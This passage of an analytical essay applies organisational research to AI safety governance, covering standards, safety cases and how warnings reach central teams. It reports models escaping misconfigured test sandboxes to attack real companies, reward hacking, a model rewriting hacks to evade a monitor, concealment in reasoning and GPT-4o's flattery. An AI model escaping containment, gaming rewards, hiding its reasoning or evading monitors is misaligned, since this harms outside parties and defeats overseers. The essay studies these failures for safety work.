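$$C = A\,D\,A^{\mathsf T}.$$

Here *A* records which developer worked on which files and *D* records which files depended on each other, so *C* shows which pairs of developers had work that depended on each other. Congruence is the share of these pairs that had a way to coordinate, such as belonging to the same team or discussing the same change request. If 20 pairs need to coordinate and 12 have a way to do so, congruence is 0.6. Developers resolved change requests significantly faster when congruence was higher.

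The result varied greatly with how they measured dependence. Links visible in the code, where one file calls a function in another, had far less effect than links visible only in the history, where developers had repeatedly changed two files together. For a central safety team, a diagram of the declared interfaces may therefore be less useful than a list of components that engineers have had to repair together.

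In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) tested whether the organisation chart could predict faults in 3,404 Windows Vista binaries (compiled program files), built from more than 50 million lines of code. Their eight measures included the number of engineers who had edited a binary, the number of those who had since left, and how far up the hierarchy the first manager whose staff had made most of the edits was. They fitted a statistical model on two thirds of the binaries, used it to predict which of the rest would be failure-prone after release, and repeated this with different random splits. The table compares this model with models built on more familiar measures. Precision is the share of flagged binaries that were failure-prone, and recall is the share of failure-prone binaries that were flagged.

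| Basis of the prediction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount of code changed | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between binaries | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of code that tests exercise | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Faults found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

This evidence comes from one product at one company, and the cause is uncertain. Difficult code may attract engineers from many departments and also fail more often, in which case a reorganisation would not fix the problem. A safety team could still use the predictor without knowing why it works, by looking first at components that people from many parts of the company have edited and that no single manager is close to.

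### Why AI is hard to divide

Engineers designed the engine and Windows part by part. A trained model has no parts of that kind. Sculley and colleagues (2015), writing from Google in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, called the problem entanglement and summed it up as "changing anything changes everything". Their paper predates today's language models, but a small example shows that the point holds even for very simple ones. Suppose a model computes a risk score from two inputs with the same spread and a correlation of 0.8, and each input truly adds one point per unit. If somebody removes one input and retrains the model, the weight on the remaining input becomes

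$$1 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.8.$$

The team that supplies the remaining input has done nothing, but an error in its data now does almost twice as much damage.

Sculley and colleagues added that firm boundaries are hard to enforce in machine learning because companies use it exactly where nobody can write down the behaviour they want. Parnas's storage module could meet its specification because the specification was easy to write. It is much harder to specify what people building a classifier can rely on in a batch of training data.

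The problem is worse because language models carry habits from one training task to another. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in February, a model in training began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that didn't mention one. The habit had spread from other training environments that did. The people who wrote the affected tasks could have searched their own work for a long time without finding the cause.

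Anthropic also trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack simulated systems. The same model before that training, and several public models, misbehaved less. So a flawed scorer in one team's environment can make a model more likely to try to break out of a sandbox that another team maintains. The experiment concentrated flawed environments on purpose, so it gives little idea of how large the effect is in an ordinary training run.

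Anthropic's remedy looked a lot like design rules. By spring its teams were producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it stopped changes to the production environments for about a month, during which it flagged problems in more than 10% of them. It now requires environments and their rewards to conform to an agreed specification, but admits that some flawed ones still get through. A specification can rule out faults people already know about, such as accidentally training a model on its own written reasoning, but nobody can list in advance every habit a model might pick up.

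Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a system and not of its parts. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Sensors in the legs probably registered a jolt when the legs unfolded, and the software interpreted the signal as a landing and shut down the engines in mid-descent. The legs and the software both worked as specified, but the designers had overlooked the effect of one on the other.

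Leveson's approach starts from the harm. Engineers write down what the whole system must never do, such as letting a model under test reach an outside organisation. They then ask which people and devices enforce each constraint, and how anyone would find out if enforcement stopped. Somebody still has to imagine the harm, but the approach gives people a reason to examine the interactions between components, which checking each component against its own specification does not.

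Experienced engineers can overlook a change in how familiar parts fit together, even when they have the new design in front of them. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, traced the history of the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Four times, a new generation of machines rearranged largely familiar parts, and each time a different company took the lead. Kasper Instruments made machines that pressed a patterned mask against the wafer during printing. When Canon introduced a machine that kept a small gap between the mask and the wafer, Kasper's engineers examined it and concluded that it was a copy of their own. They had missed the need for a far more precise mechanism to set the gap.

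Henderson and Clark's explanation is organisational. Once a design has settled, a company builds its teams, communication channels and habits of attention around the existing connections between parts. Engineers still notice changes inside the parts, but they have no obvious team to tell when a connection changes.

Something similar seems to have happened with tests of AI models' hacking skills, in which a model attacks invented companies on a simulated network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concedes that such a network may look low-risk because nothing in it is real, and that the company has to change this way of thinking as models become more capable. Isolating the network is mostly a matter of tidiness when the model is weak, but it protects everyone on the internet when the model is strong, even though the network itself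 may look exactly the same.

### How boundaries shape responsibility

Interfaces also influence what people believe they are responsible for. Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"*, interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, universities and open-source projects about guidelines for responsible AI, which often tell engineers to consider how their systems might cause harm. Many of the engineers did not think they had the responsibility, power or ability to answer the questions in these guidelines. They tended to assign the work to whoever came before or after them in the supply chain.

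An honest engineer could easily arrive at this view. Someone who builds a general-purpose module cannot know all its uses, and someone who builds a product on it cannot see how it was made. Information hiding is meant to create this ignorance, but it becomes a problem when each concludes that the other is responsible for the harm. The study's 27 interviews show how engineers reason about this, but not how common the reasoning is or how often it leads to an accident. Experiments on divided work are better suited to those questions.

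Widder and Nafus suggest that people start from their own position and ask what they owe to those they actually deal with, on either side of the boundary, rather than that each engineer be asked to understand the whole system. In a company, this could mean that the builder of a module finds out what its next user is relying on, which is a much smaller task than predicting every consequence.

### The misconfigured tests of 2026

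In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google reached real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The test machines should have been sealed but had internet access. Irregular, a start-up, was the outside tester for all three companies.

| Company and model | When | What the company said about the internet access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: an early Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model | The earliest in January 2026; Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July and a fourth in September | A misunderstanding with its partner; neither side knew |
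| Meta: Muse Spark | Disclosed in August 2026 | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Google: Gemini | May 2026; Google confirmed it in September | Irregular ran the test; Google worked with its partner on changes to the partner's testing processes |

Anthropic named Irregular in its July account of three incidents, and later said of a fourth that the same partner had built all four evaluations. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson, via CNN, as saying that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had "inadvertently" given the model access. The account of Google's case comes from The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

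OpenAI's position is less clear. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) includes OpenAI among the companies whose models got out during tests with Irregular, and The Irish Times links Irregular to the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That link is doubtful. According to Anthropic's summary of OpenAI's disclosure, the models in the Hugging Face case broke out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw. At Anthropic, Meta and Google, the connection was open. Irregular told NPR (2026) that Meta's case was the same kind as Anthropic's.

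None of these companies has said publicly who was supposed to seal the machines. Meta's wording implies that the error was Irregular's. Anthropic said the fault was in its partner's environment, but added that both sides could have validated the connections beforehand or watched the logs, and that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Irregular told ETV Bharat that it had fixed all known issues "on our end" (*Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*, 2026). It has also published a report on its role. The report drew criticism for leaving questions unanswered, according to a story in The Record listed in Techmeme's *AI evaluation lab Irregular's report on its role in hacking incidents*. Irregular set up the environments, so it was best placed to seal them, and its clients probably relied on it to do so. It is not publicly known whether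 any contract required this.

Anthropic's assumption is better documented. Its prompts told the model that the environment was a simulation without internet access. The two companies needed this assumption to hold between them, but the prompt stated it as fact to the model, which had no part in configuring the machines. Nothing in Anthropic's account shows that anyone was responsible for making it true or checking it before a run. Irregular's side is known mainly from Anthropic, which reports that Irregular was also unaware of the open connection.

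Several other choices were reasonable only if the machines were sealed. Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards that normally block attacks, to measure their full ability. One invented target company shared its name with a real website, which would hardly have mattered on a closed network. Meta's test had the same flaw (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), as did one of Google's. Each decision could pass a review limited to its own component.

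Anthropic's August rules for outside testers turn many of these hidden assumptions into requirements. Testers must by default run evaluations without internet access and verify the configuration before each one. Every prompt must state which targets are in scope. It should also tell the model not to use the internet, whereas the old prompts said there was no internet access. Testers should also confirm that an exercise can be solved. This affects safety as well as the quality of the exercise, because a model that cannot reach its target will often look for another way, which makes an escape more likely. A more general form of these rules is an agreement that states what each side assumes and guarantees.

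An ordinary connection test would probably have found the fault, and running one took no tacit skill, so one could object that dispersed knowledge had little to do with it. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during a test is a matter of "basic control measures". The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called misconfigurations with testing partners unacceptable when so much is at stake. But a team that believes its partner has already cut the machines off from the internet has little reason to run a connection test. An easy remedy is for the interface to include evidence, such as a fresh test result that the partner sends before each run.

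The shared contractor, Irregular, also linked companies that had no interface with each other. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, and notified Irregular on 27 July. Irregular told ETV Bharat that it informed all affected companies in late July, when the Gemini test was about two months old and the earliest Anthropic incident about six months old. A central safety team at Google could not have learned from Anthropic's January incident, because Anthropic had not noticed it. Irregular was the only party that could have compared the companies' cases if it had been looking.

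In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It revised this in September, after closer analysis found that the models had explained away evidence that the internet was real and had been reckless in pursuing their task. In a simulated replication of a misconfigured test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened on sealed machines. But a prompt that sets limits works as an interface only as far as the model follows it. Mythos 5 seems to have reasoned its way past its limits, which a programmer's module cannot do with its specification.

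Anthropic tested whether a new monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after a run, would have caught the incidents. It would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. The monitor was a separate component meant to catch the model's mistakes, but it would have repeated this one. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour.

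METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the Anthropic incidents with access to transcripts and staff. This investigation is separate from METR's 5 November report on Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Irregular has cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them, according to a person who spoke to Semafor. Banning all connections makes the interface much simpler because the rule is easy to state and check. It also makes the tests less realistic, and Anthropic expects that some evaluations will still need the internet. For those, Anthropic and Irregular will have to agree on which connections a model may use and who will be watching.

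## Standards that say what a component must achieve

Anthropic's August rules for outside testers are a standard because they apply to every tester, not only to Irregular. A standard sets one requirement for many components, so a central team doesn't have to negotiate each interface separately. But the team has to decide what to require of components it knows only from the outside. How much it needs to know about them depends on whether it prescribes a method, a result or a planning process.

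### What the author of a standard has to know

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) draws this distinction for governments and the companies they regulate. For example, a regulator can order a dairy to heat its milk to a certain temperature, or it can set a limit on the bacteria in the finished milk. It can also order the dairy to work out for itself where contamination could enter, and to write and follow a plan for preventing it.

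The regulator has to know what works in every dairy the order covers if it prescribes the temperature. It can set the limit on bacteria without knowing the methods, but it has to be able to measure the result and know how much is too much. It can require a plan without knowing beforehand what works or how much is too much, but it must be able to tell a serious plan from a poor one. Coglianese and Lazer concluded that requiring plans suits cases where the regulated companies differ a lot and results are hard to measure.

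AI companies use all of these. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company's safety framework requires safeguards for Astra even inside the company. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints (saved copies of the model), which is a method. It also doesn't allow internal use until the model passes a set of alignment tests, which is a result. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) is an example of planning. Anthropic wrote it to carry out its own safety framework, and uses some 60 pages to argue how Claude Mythos Preview could cause serious harm and what would prevent it.

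| What the centre prescribes | What its author must know | AI example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A method | What works in every component covered | Encrypt all checkpoints | A team complies, but the method does not suit its component or is out of date |
| A result | What to measure, and how much is enough | Pass alignment tests before internal use | The team meets the target, and the harm occurs where nobody measured |
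| A plan | How to recognise a serious analysis | Write a risk report | The team writes whatever will satisfy the reader |

Encryption works much the same way whatever a checkpoint contains, so a central team can safely prescribe it. Training environments differ far more, and nobody can directly measure the worst harms a flawed one might lead to, so by Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning the team should rely on planning for them. Methods also age quickly in this field. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI considered its safety rulebook outdated and was rewriting it, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal testing.

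A standard must also define which activities it covers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has released. It also applies to models used internally, but only for certain risks, such as a model getting around oversight. OpenAI's September training guidelines apply to reinforcement learning (RL), the stage in which a model practises tasks and automatic graders score its attempts, but not to deployment. Each limit may be sensible on its own, but somebody has to check for activities that neither document covers.

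### Guarantees that hold only under assumptions

A required result usually holds only in certain conditions. Engineers can make the conditions explicit by writing the requirement as an agreement in two parts, an assumption *A* about the component's surroundings and a guarantee *G* that the component's team gives if the assumption holds:

$$A \Rightarrow G.$$

Computer scientists have used agreements of this form since at least the 1980s to reason about programs that run at the same time. If *A* is false, the component satisfies its agreement whatever it does. So anyone who relies on *G* needs to know who is keeping *A* true.

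Suppose a company's classifier team guarantees that its classifier catches 95% of harmful requests, assuming that the requests are in English. The product team has a rule of its own, which is to send every request through the classifier. The product then launches in other languages, where the classifier catches only 60%. If a fifth of harmful requests now arrive in those languages, the overall rate is

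$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.60 = 0.88.$$

Neither team has broken its rule. The classifier still catches 95% of harmful requests in English, and the product still sends it everything. But the overall catch rate has fallen from 95% to 88%, so the classifier now misses 12 harmful requests in every 100 instead of five, and eight of those 12 are in the new languages. The rate could fall further without either team changing anything, because people who want harmful answers will find out which languages work. If they all switched to those languages, it would fall to 60%.

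The company could require a new guarantee before any launch outside the stated assumption. It could also have a program detect the language of each request and hold back any the guarantee does not cover. Either would work here because "in English" is easy to state and check. The harder problem is that the classifier team might never have listed this assumption. If all its test data was in English, nobody may have thought of language as a condition. The team could also overlook the assumptions that requests are short or that each one makes sense without the messages before it.

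Later versions can also cause problems. A team can safely replace its component with one that assumes less or guarantees more. But suppose a new classifier catches 97% of harmful requests in English, provided they are under 2,000 words. It will look like an improvement to other teams, but a team whose users paste in whole documents can no longer rely on it.

Anthropic's risk report contains a real example of such a guarantee. The company has a monitor that reads a model's attempts during RL and looks for reward hacks, which are tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly. In a test on realistic examples, the monitor flagged about 90% of the hacks often enough for staff to treat them as a severe problem. Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite examples that the monitor reliably caught to make them harder to detect. After one rewrite, all of them still counted as severe.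 When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% dropped below that level.

Anthropic regards the 50-edit version as unrealistically hard because it does not train models against this monitor. The absence of such training is an assumption in the sense above, and keeping it true depends mainly on the people who build training environments and choose graders, not on those who run the monitor.

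One of the hacks that the monitor missed shows how two safeguards can interfere with each other even when both work roughly as their designers intended. Anthropic sometimes tells a model during training that a particular trick is allowed, so that learning the trick doesn't also teach the model to be dishonest in general. The monitor read such an instruction, treated the trick as permitted and did not flag it.

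Assumptions can also be circular. The builders of a sandbox may accept a small gap because they expect a monitor to catch any escape, while the monitor's builders ignore some kinds of escape because they expect the sandbox to prevent them. Each guarantee then holds under its own assumptions, but a single escape can defeat both. At least one of the teams therefore has to show that its safeguard works without the other. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the breach of Hugging Face, and it no longer relies on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. It also regularly has its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes.

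### Error budgets, and harm that nobody can count

A standard can leave the local team a lot of freedom if the centre can count failures. Google's engineers described one way of doing this in *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer and colleagues, 2016). Each service has a target, such as working 99.9% of the time. There are 43,200 minutes in 30 days, so the service may fail for

$$0.001 \times 43{,}200 = 43.2 \text{ minutes}.$$

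This is its error budget, and the team that develops the service may use it as it likes. It might release a risky new feature that causes a half-hour breakdown, or release small changes every day and lose a minute occasionally. As long as some of the budget remains, nobody at the centre needs to approve a release. Once it is gone, releases stop until the service is reliable enough again. The centre needs to know only the target and the minutes used, while the team applies what it knows about its own software. The team also has little reason to hide a risk from a reviewer, since any failure uses up its own budget.

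Parts of AI safety work could run this way. A product team might have a budget for harmless requests that the safeguards block by mistake. These mistakes happen often, each does about the same amount of harm, and the company can make up for a bad week.

A budget for severe harm doesn't work, mainly because the team has nothing to count until a disaster has happened. Suppose a company will accept at most one disaster in a thousand years of running a service, but the service is ten times as dangerous as that. The chance of five years without a disaster is about 99.5% at the acceptable level of risk and about 95% at the actual level. In both cases the team will almost certainly see an unspent budget and conclude that it can take more risk. If a disaster happens, it uses up the whole budget at once, and stopping releases afterwards will not undo the harm.

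Testing provides limited assurance about rare failures. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and counted about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as for its predecessor. Such a test is useful for comparing two models on misbehaviour common enough to appear in it. But if a kind of failure never appears in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as about 3/*n*. For 54,000 tasks, this is one in 18,000, so a model that carried out 100,000 tasks a day could fail in this way five or six times daily. This calculation also assumes that the model behaves in real use as it does in the simulation. OpenAI later revised Astra's card to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

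A company could instead budget for something it can count, such as the minutes for which a monitor is switched off. This is better than nothing, but the minutes are not interchangeable. A 43-minute website outage affects whichever users happen to be there, whereas a capable model, or a person misusing it, might learn when or where the monitor is off and exploit the gap. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* similarly argues that methods for controlling untrusted models are roughly as good as their weakest spot. A monitor that covers 99.9% of traffic may be of little use if a model can tell which traffic it misses.

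### Making the local team argue the case

If the central team can neither prescribe a safe method nor measure the result, it can still ask the local team to explain why its component is safe. A safety case is a demanding form of explanation that must include the argument connecting the team's evidence to its claim.

The argument is the part that draws out local knowledge. Suppose the product team had to support the claim that its safeguards block nearly all harmful requests, and its evidence was the classifier's 95%. The team would have to argue that the requests in the classifier's test resemble those its own users send. Whoever wrote that argument would probably notice that the test was in English and the product wasn't. The central team only has to ask how the evidence supports the claim and recognise when the answer is weak, even if it never thought about languages.

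OpenAI has begun to apply this idea to training. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any RL run of a frontier model. OpenAI calls this an aspirational "north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. By November, OpenAI counted safety cases among its new processes and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal to public use.

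The September document also offers initial guidelines on what such a case should contain. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, these include cleaning the training data with both AI agents and manual review, and using checkpoints from the run to attack the sandboxes and find gaps. Developers should also keep transcripts in storage that nobody can alter, track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and stop work if that rate exceeds set limits. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure this would be enough, but thought it would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI did all of it.

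Most of these guidelines prescribe methods, and a few require results. A team could follow all of them without arguing that its own run is safe. Six months earlier, researchers in safety assurance, the field that safety cases come from, had criticised AI companies on related grounds. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and argues that work on AI has borrowed the name but left out much of the practice.

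Feakins and colleagues mainly object that much of the AI literature starts the safety case too late. In established industries, engineers start it when they start the design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. In much of the AI literature, developers instead finish a model, test it for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and then argue that they may release it. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines. An engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and the tests before release are one step in the argument. An AI developer that relies on the final tests is claiming only that it could not find a problem.

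They also found faults in how AI researchers build the arguments. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack is backed by evidence, but with no argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The omission matters because in that argument the people who ran the test would have to take a position on whether the model was really trying.

The comparison with engines is a little unfair to AI companies, because an aircraft engineer can calculate what a change to a blade will do, but nobody can work out from the design of a training run what the model will be like. AI companies therefore have to rely partly on testing at the end. But they should still record their decisions, such as which data they removed and why, or who accepted a known flaw in an environment.

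OpenAI's guidelines answer part of the complaint by bringing safety documentation forward from release to training, but another part may still apply. Feakins and colleagues object to splitting the safety argument by stage, for example into a separate case for the first phase of training, because a decision at one stage affects the others. They also object to turning safety arguments into fixed standards, since a safety case is supposed to change with the system. A list of good practices for RL alone risks both problems. OpenAI expects its list to evolve, and its stage-by-stage reviews could address the first problem if each review reopened the previous one's conclusions.

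People also disagree about whether safety cases make developers think worse. Greenblatt, a critic whom Feakins and colleagues discuss, believes that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A team that has to argue that its system is safe will tend to look for reasons why it is. Safety engineers call this failure paper safety, meaning a document that confirms what everyone had already decided. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case rests on a search for hazards that begins long before anyone has a conclusion to defend. That describes good practice, but a team with a launch date has a motive to do the search badly, just as it has a motive to write a flattering report.

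One proposed remedy is to write a "risk case" as well, arguing that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical. They note that Britain's Ministry of Defence has considered and rejected risk cases, and that the idea began as a replacement for safety cases rather than an addition to them. A risk case's value inside an AI company would probably depend on who wrote it, because someone from outside the local team would have less to lose by finding a hazard but would also know less about where to look.

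### A training rule that two companies broke without noticing

Even a clear rule that is easy to follow can fail if nobody can see when it is broken. Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of bad intentions. If a grader also reads it during RL and gives lower scores for such signs, the model may learn to stop writing down its bad intentions while still having them. AI companies therefore try to keep the reasoning hidden from graders.

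Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that a technical error had let the code that assigns rewards see Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of RL episodes, where an episode is one attempt at a task. The error affected environments for operating a computer through its screen, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It had also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, noted that a separate error had already exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples, near the end of training. With the older Opus 4, the cause seems to have been that Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted a rule against exposing reasoning to the reward code.

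In the same post, Redwood Research congratulated OpenAI on apparently avoiding the problem, but OpenAI hadn't avoided it. OpenAI later built a system that automatically detects when graders can see a model's reasoning, scanned its past training runs and found cases in several recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says this happened in 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, though that percentage may cover only part of the training. Nothing suggests that OpenAI knew about this before the scan.

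An exposed environment gives little sign that anything is wrong. The model practises, the grader returns scores and the scores go up. Redwood Research guesses, and stresses that it is only guessing, that many groups at Anthropic were building environments in parallel, that any of them could make the mistake, and that nobody was responsible for making sure that none did. It estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours of one person's time. That is easier to say afterwards, but the arithmetic supports it for the larger error. If 8% of episodes are exposed, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains at least one is

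$$1 - 0.92^{100} \approx 0.9998.$$

At 1.5% the chance is about 78%, and at 0.01% it is about 1%. The person reading the sample would also have to know to look for exposed reasoning.

Redwood Research also suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in finished attempts and runs the grader again. If the score moves by more than the grader's usual variation, the grader has access to the reasoning. With this test, the central team could require a result instead of prescribing a method, and it could do so for every environment without understanding how any of them works.

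Anthropic does not know how much the error affected Mythos Preview. In a test where a model has to complete a secret task without a monitor noticing, the success rate on transcripts with long reasoning rose from about zero to 3.8%. Anthropic thinks the error could plausibly have improved the model's ability to keep secrets, but Mythos Preview is also more capable than its predecessors in general. In OpenAI's case, Redwood Research mostly agreed with the company that the effect was probably small.

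A developer could follow the rule perfectly and still train a model that conceals things in its reasoning. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A model could inherit a habit of concealment this way even if no grader in the current run saw its reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, and is less likely to include incriminating information. The company now measures how well monitors can read its models, both during training and before deployment. These tests can reveal a decline whatever its cause, but only if they provoke the kind of concealment involved.

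## How local knowledge reaches the centre

A central team can scan every training run for exposed reasoning because it already knows that this is a problem. But it hears about unfamiliar hazards mainly from the people who come across them. Someone has to notice the hazard, recognise that it concerns safety, record it and send it to the right person, who then has to act.

The data team's filter, which has skipped one supplier's files since June, shows how a warning can be lost at any step. An engineer may notice only that the nightly run finishes sooner, and few people investigate a job that has become faster. If she investigates, she may mistake the fault for an ordinary bug, because nobody has told her that the filter removes instructions for growing pathogens. She may fix it without recording that a model has already trained on the unscreened files. If she records it, the note may get no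 further than her manager, who has promised the next dataset by Friday. If it reaches the central team, a reviewer who has good test results for that model may decide that the note doesn't justify a delay.

Suppose each step works four times in five, whatever happens at the others. The share of hazards that lead to action is then

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33.$$

If a warning must pass through five steps that each work four times in five, about 33% of hazards lead to action, and perfecting one step raises this only to 41%. The choice of which step to repair matters a great deal when one is much weaker than the rest. If reviewers act on only one warning in ten and the other four steps still work four times in five, about 4% of hazards lead to action. A perfect reporting form would raise that to 5%, while reviewers who always acted would raise it to 41%. So a company should find out where its warnings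 stop before it designs a new form.

### Passing up only the exceptions

No central team could read everything that local staff notice, so the staff have to choose what to pass on. Garicano explains in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (2000) why it makes sense to choose by difficulty. Finding the person who can solve a given problem takes effort. An organisation can avoid much of that effort through management by exception, in which the people who do the work learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest up to specialists.

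A little arithmetic shows what it saves. Suppose each local employee meets one safety question a day and passes up a share *q* of them, and each question passed up takes a fraction *h* of a central reviewer's day. An employee then uses *h* × *q* of her day, so she can serve

$$\frac{1}{h\,q}$$

people. If *h* is 0.1, or 48 minutes of an eight-hour day, and *q* is 0.05, she can serve 200. If *q* rises to 0.20, she can serve only 50.

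The share is likely to rise when a model or product is new, because the staff haven't yet learned the common cases. If the company still has one reviewer for 200 people, she now gets 40 questions a day instead of 10 and has 12 minutes for each. Like Aghion and Tirole's overloaded superior, she will start to approve things she hasn't understood. An AI tool that halved her time per question would let her serve twice as many people, unless the staff responded by asking twice as often.

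The weak point of the arrangement is that people must recognise what they do not know. If the engineer takes the skipped files for an ordinary bug, she fixes it herself and does not tell the central team. Suppose 10 questions in 100 need the central team and the staff recognise half of them. Then *q* is 0.05 and the reviewer can comfortably serve her 200 people, but each day she answers 10 questions and never hears of another 10 that needed her. A very capable staff might have only five such questions in 100 and recognise them all, which would give the same *q*, so a low number of questions is little evidence that the staff are recognising the ones they should send her.

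She could also read a random 1% of the questions the staff settled themselves, provided they left a record she can read. She could then serve about 168 people instead of 200, but she would find a missed question roughly every 12 working days, which is often enough to show her that the staff are missing some.

### What documentation leaves out

Such records are often poor. For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, Nahar, Lewis and colleagues (2021) interviewed 45 people at 28 organisations that build products with machine learning. Training data was the most common source of friction. In most of the organisations, one team built the model and another collected and understood the data, and the written descriptions of the data were almost never sufficient. The model builders picked up the missing details in conversation and kept them in their heads. One model builder said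 colleagues "just dump features" (separate items of information) into a shared database, which had up to 10,000 features in each row.

More diligent writing would solve only part of this. A specification can seem clear to its author and still leave the reader to guess. One interviewee had given the same specification to several labelling companies, and their labels disagreed widely. Another wanted to spend a week or two with one person who knew the data, because without constant contact he would misunderstand something and build on the mistake. Documents also go out of date. Other teams changed data sources without announcing it, and most of the organisations had no monitoring to detect the changes. The supplier's new file format is one such problem.

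The interviews also suggest why staff may fail to see that a problem concerns safety. Model teams usually received requirements for accuracy, data privacy and data security, and rarely for anything else. Only two interviewees from model teams reported a fairness requirement. An engineer who has never received a safety requirement for her component has little reason to connect a bug in it with safety.

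Nahar and colleagues conducted their interviews before today's language models, mostly with people outside the big technology companies. They interviewed no dedicated data experts, so the complaints about documentation come from the people who had to use it. A large AI company may well document its data better, but communication is still a burden in more recent research. *Exploring CoCo Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* (2026), a study from the semiconductor industry, treats communication as an integral part of building machine-learning systems, but one that can take effort away from development. A central safety team would probably learn more by spending two days with the data team than by asking it for a longer document.

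### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off

A warning nearly reached the centre in the case of the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A few days later the company published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). This is OpenAI's own version of events, but the company admits more in it than companies usually do in such accounts.

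The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and of user feedback. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have led the model to flatter users. OpenAI believes that the changes, including the new reward for users' ratings, weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

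Before a launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users (an A/B test). Experienced staff also talked with the model at length to judge its behaviour, a step the company informally called "vibe checks". The automated tests generally looked good and the trial users seemed to like the model, but some of the expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

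None of the testers explicitly reported flattery, although people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk for some time. Some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. No launch test measured flattery either. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. If the testers had talked to these researchers, they might have been able to say what was bothering them.

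OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's subjective impressions. It launched the update, and later called this the wrong decision. The choice is understandable, since the results came from many users and the unease came from a handful of staff. But the trial was a poor way to detect a model that had learned to please people. Its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which training had just rewarded the model for earning, so this fault would improve the model's results.

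Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault in its behaviour, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. When they are uneasy, the chance of a fault is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = 0.25.$$

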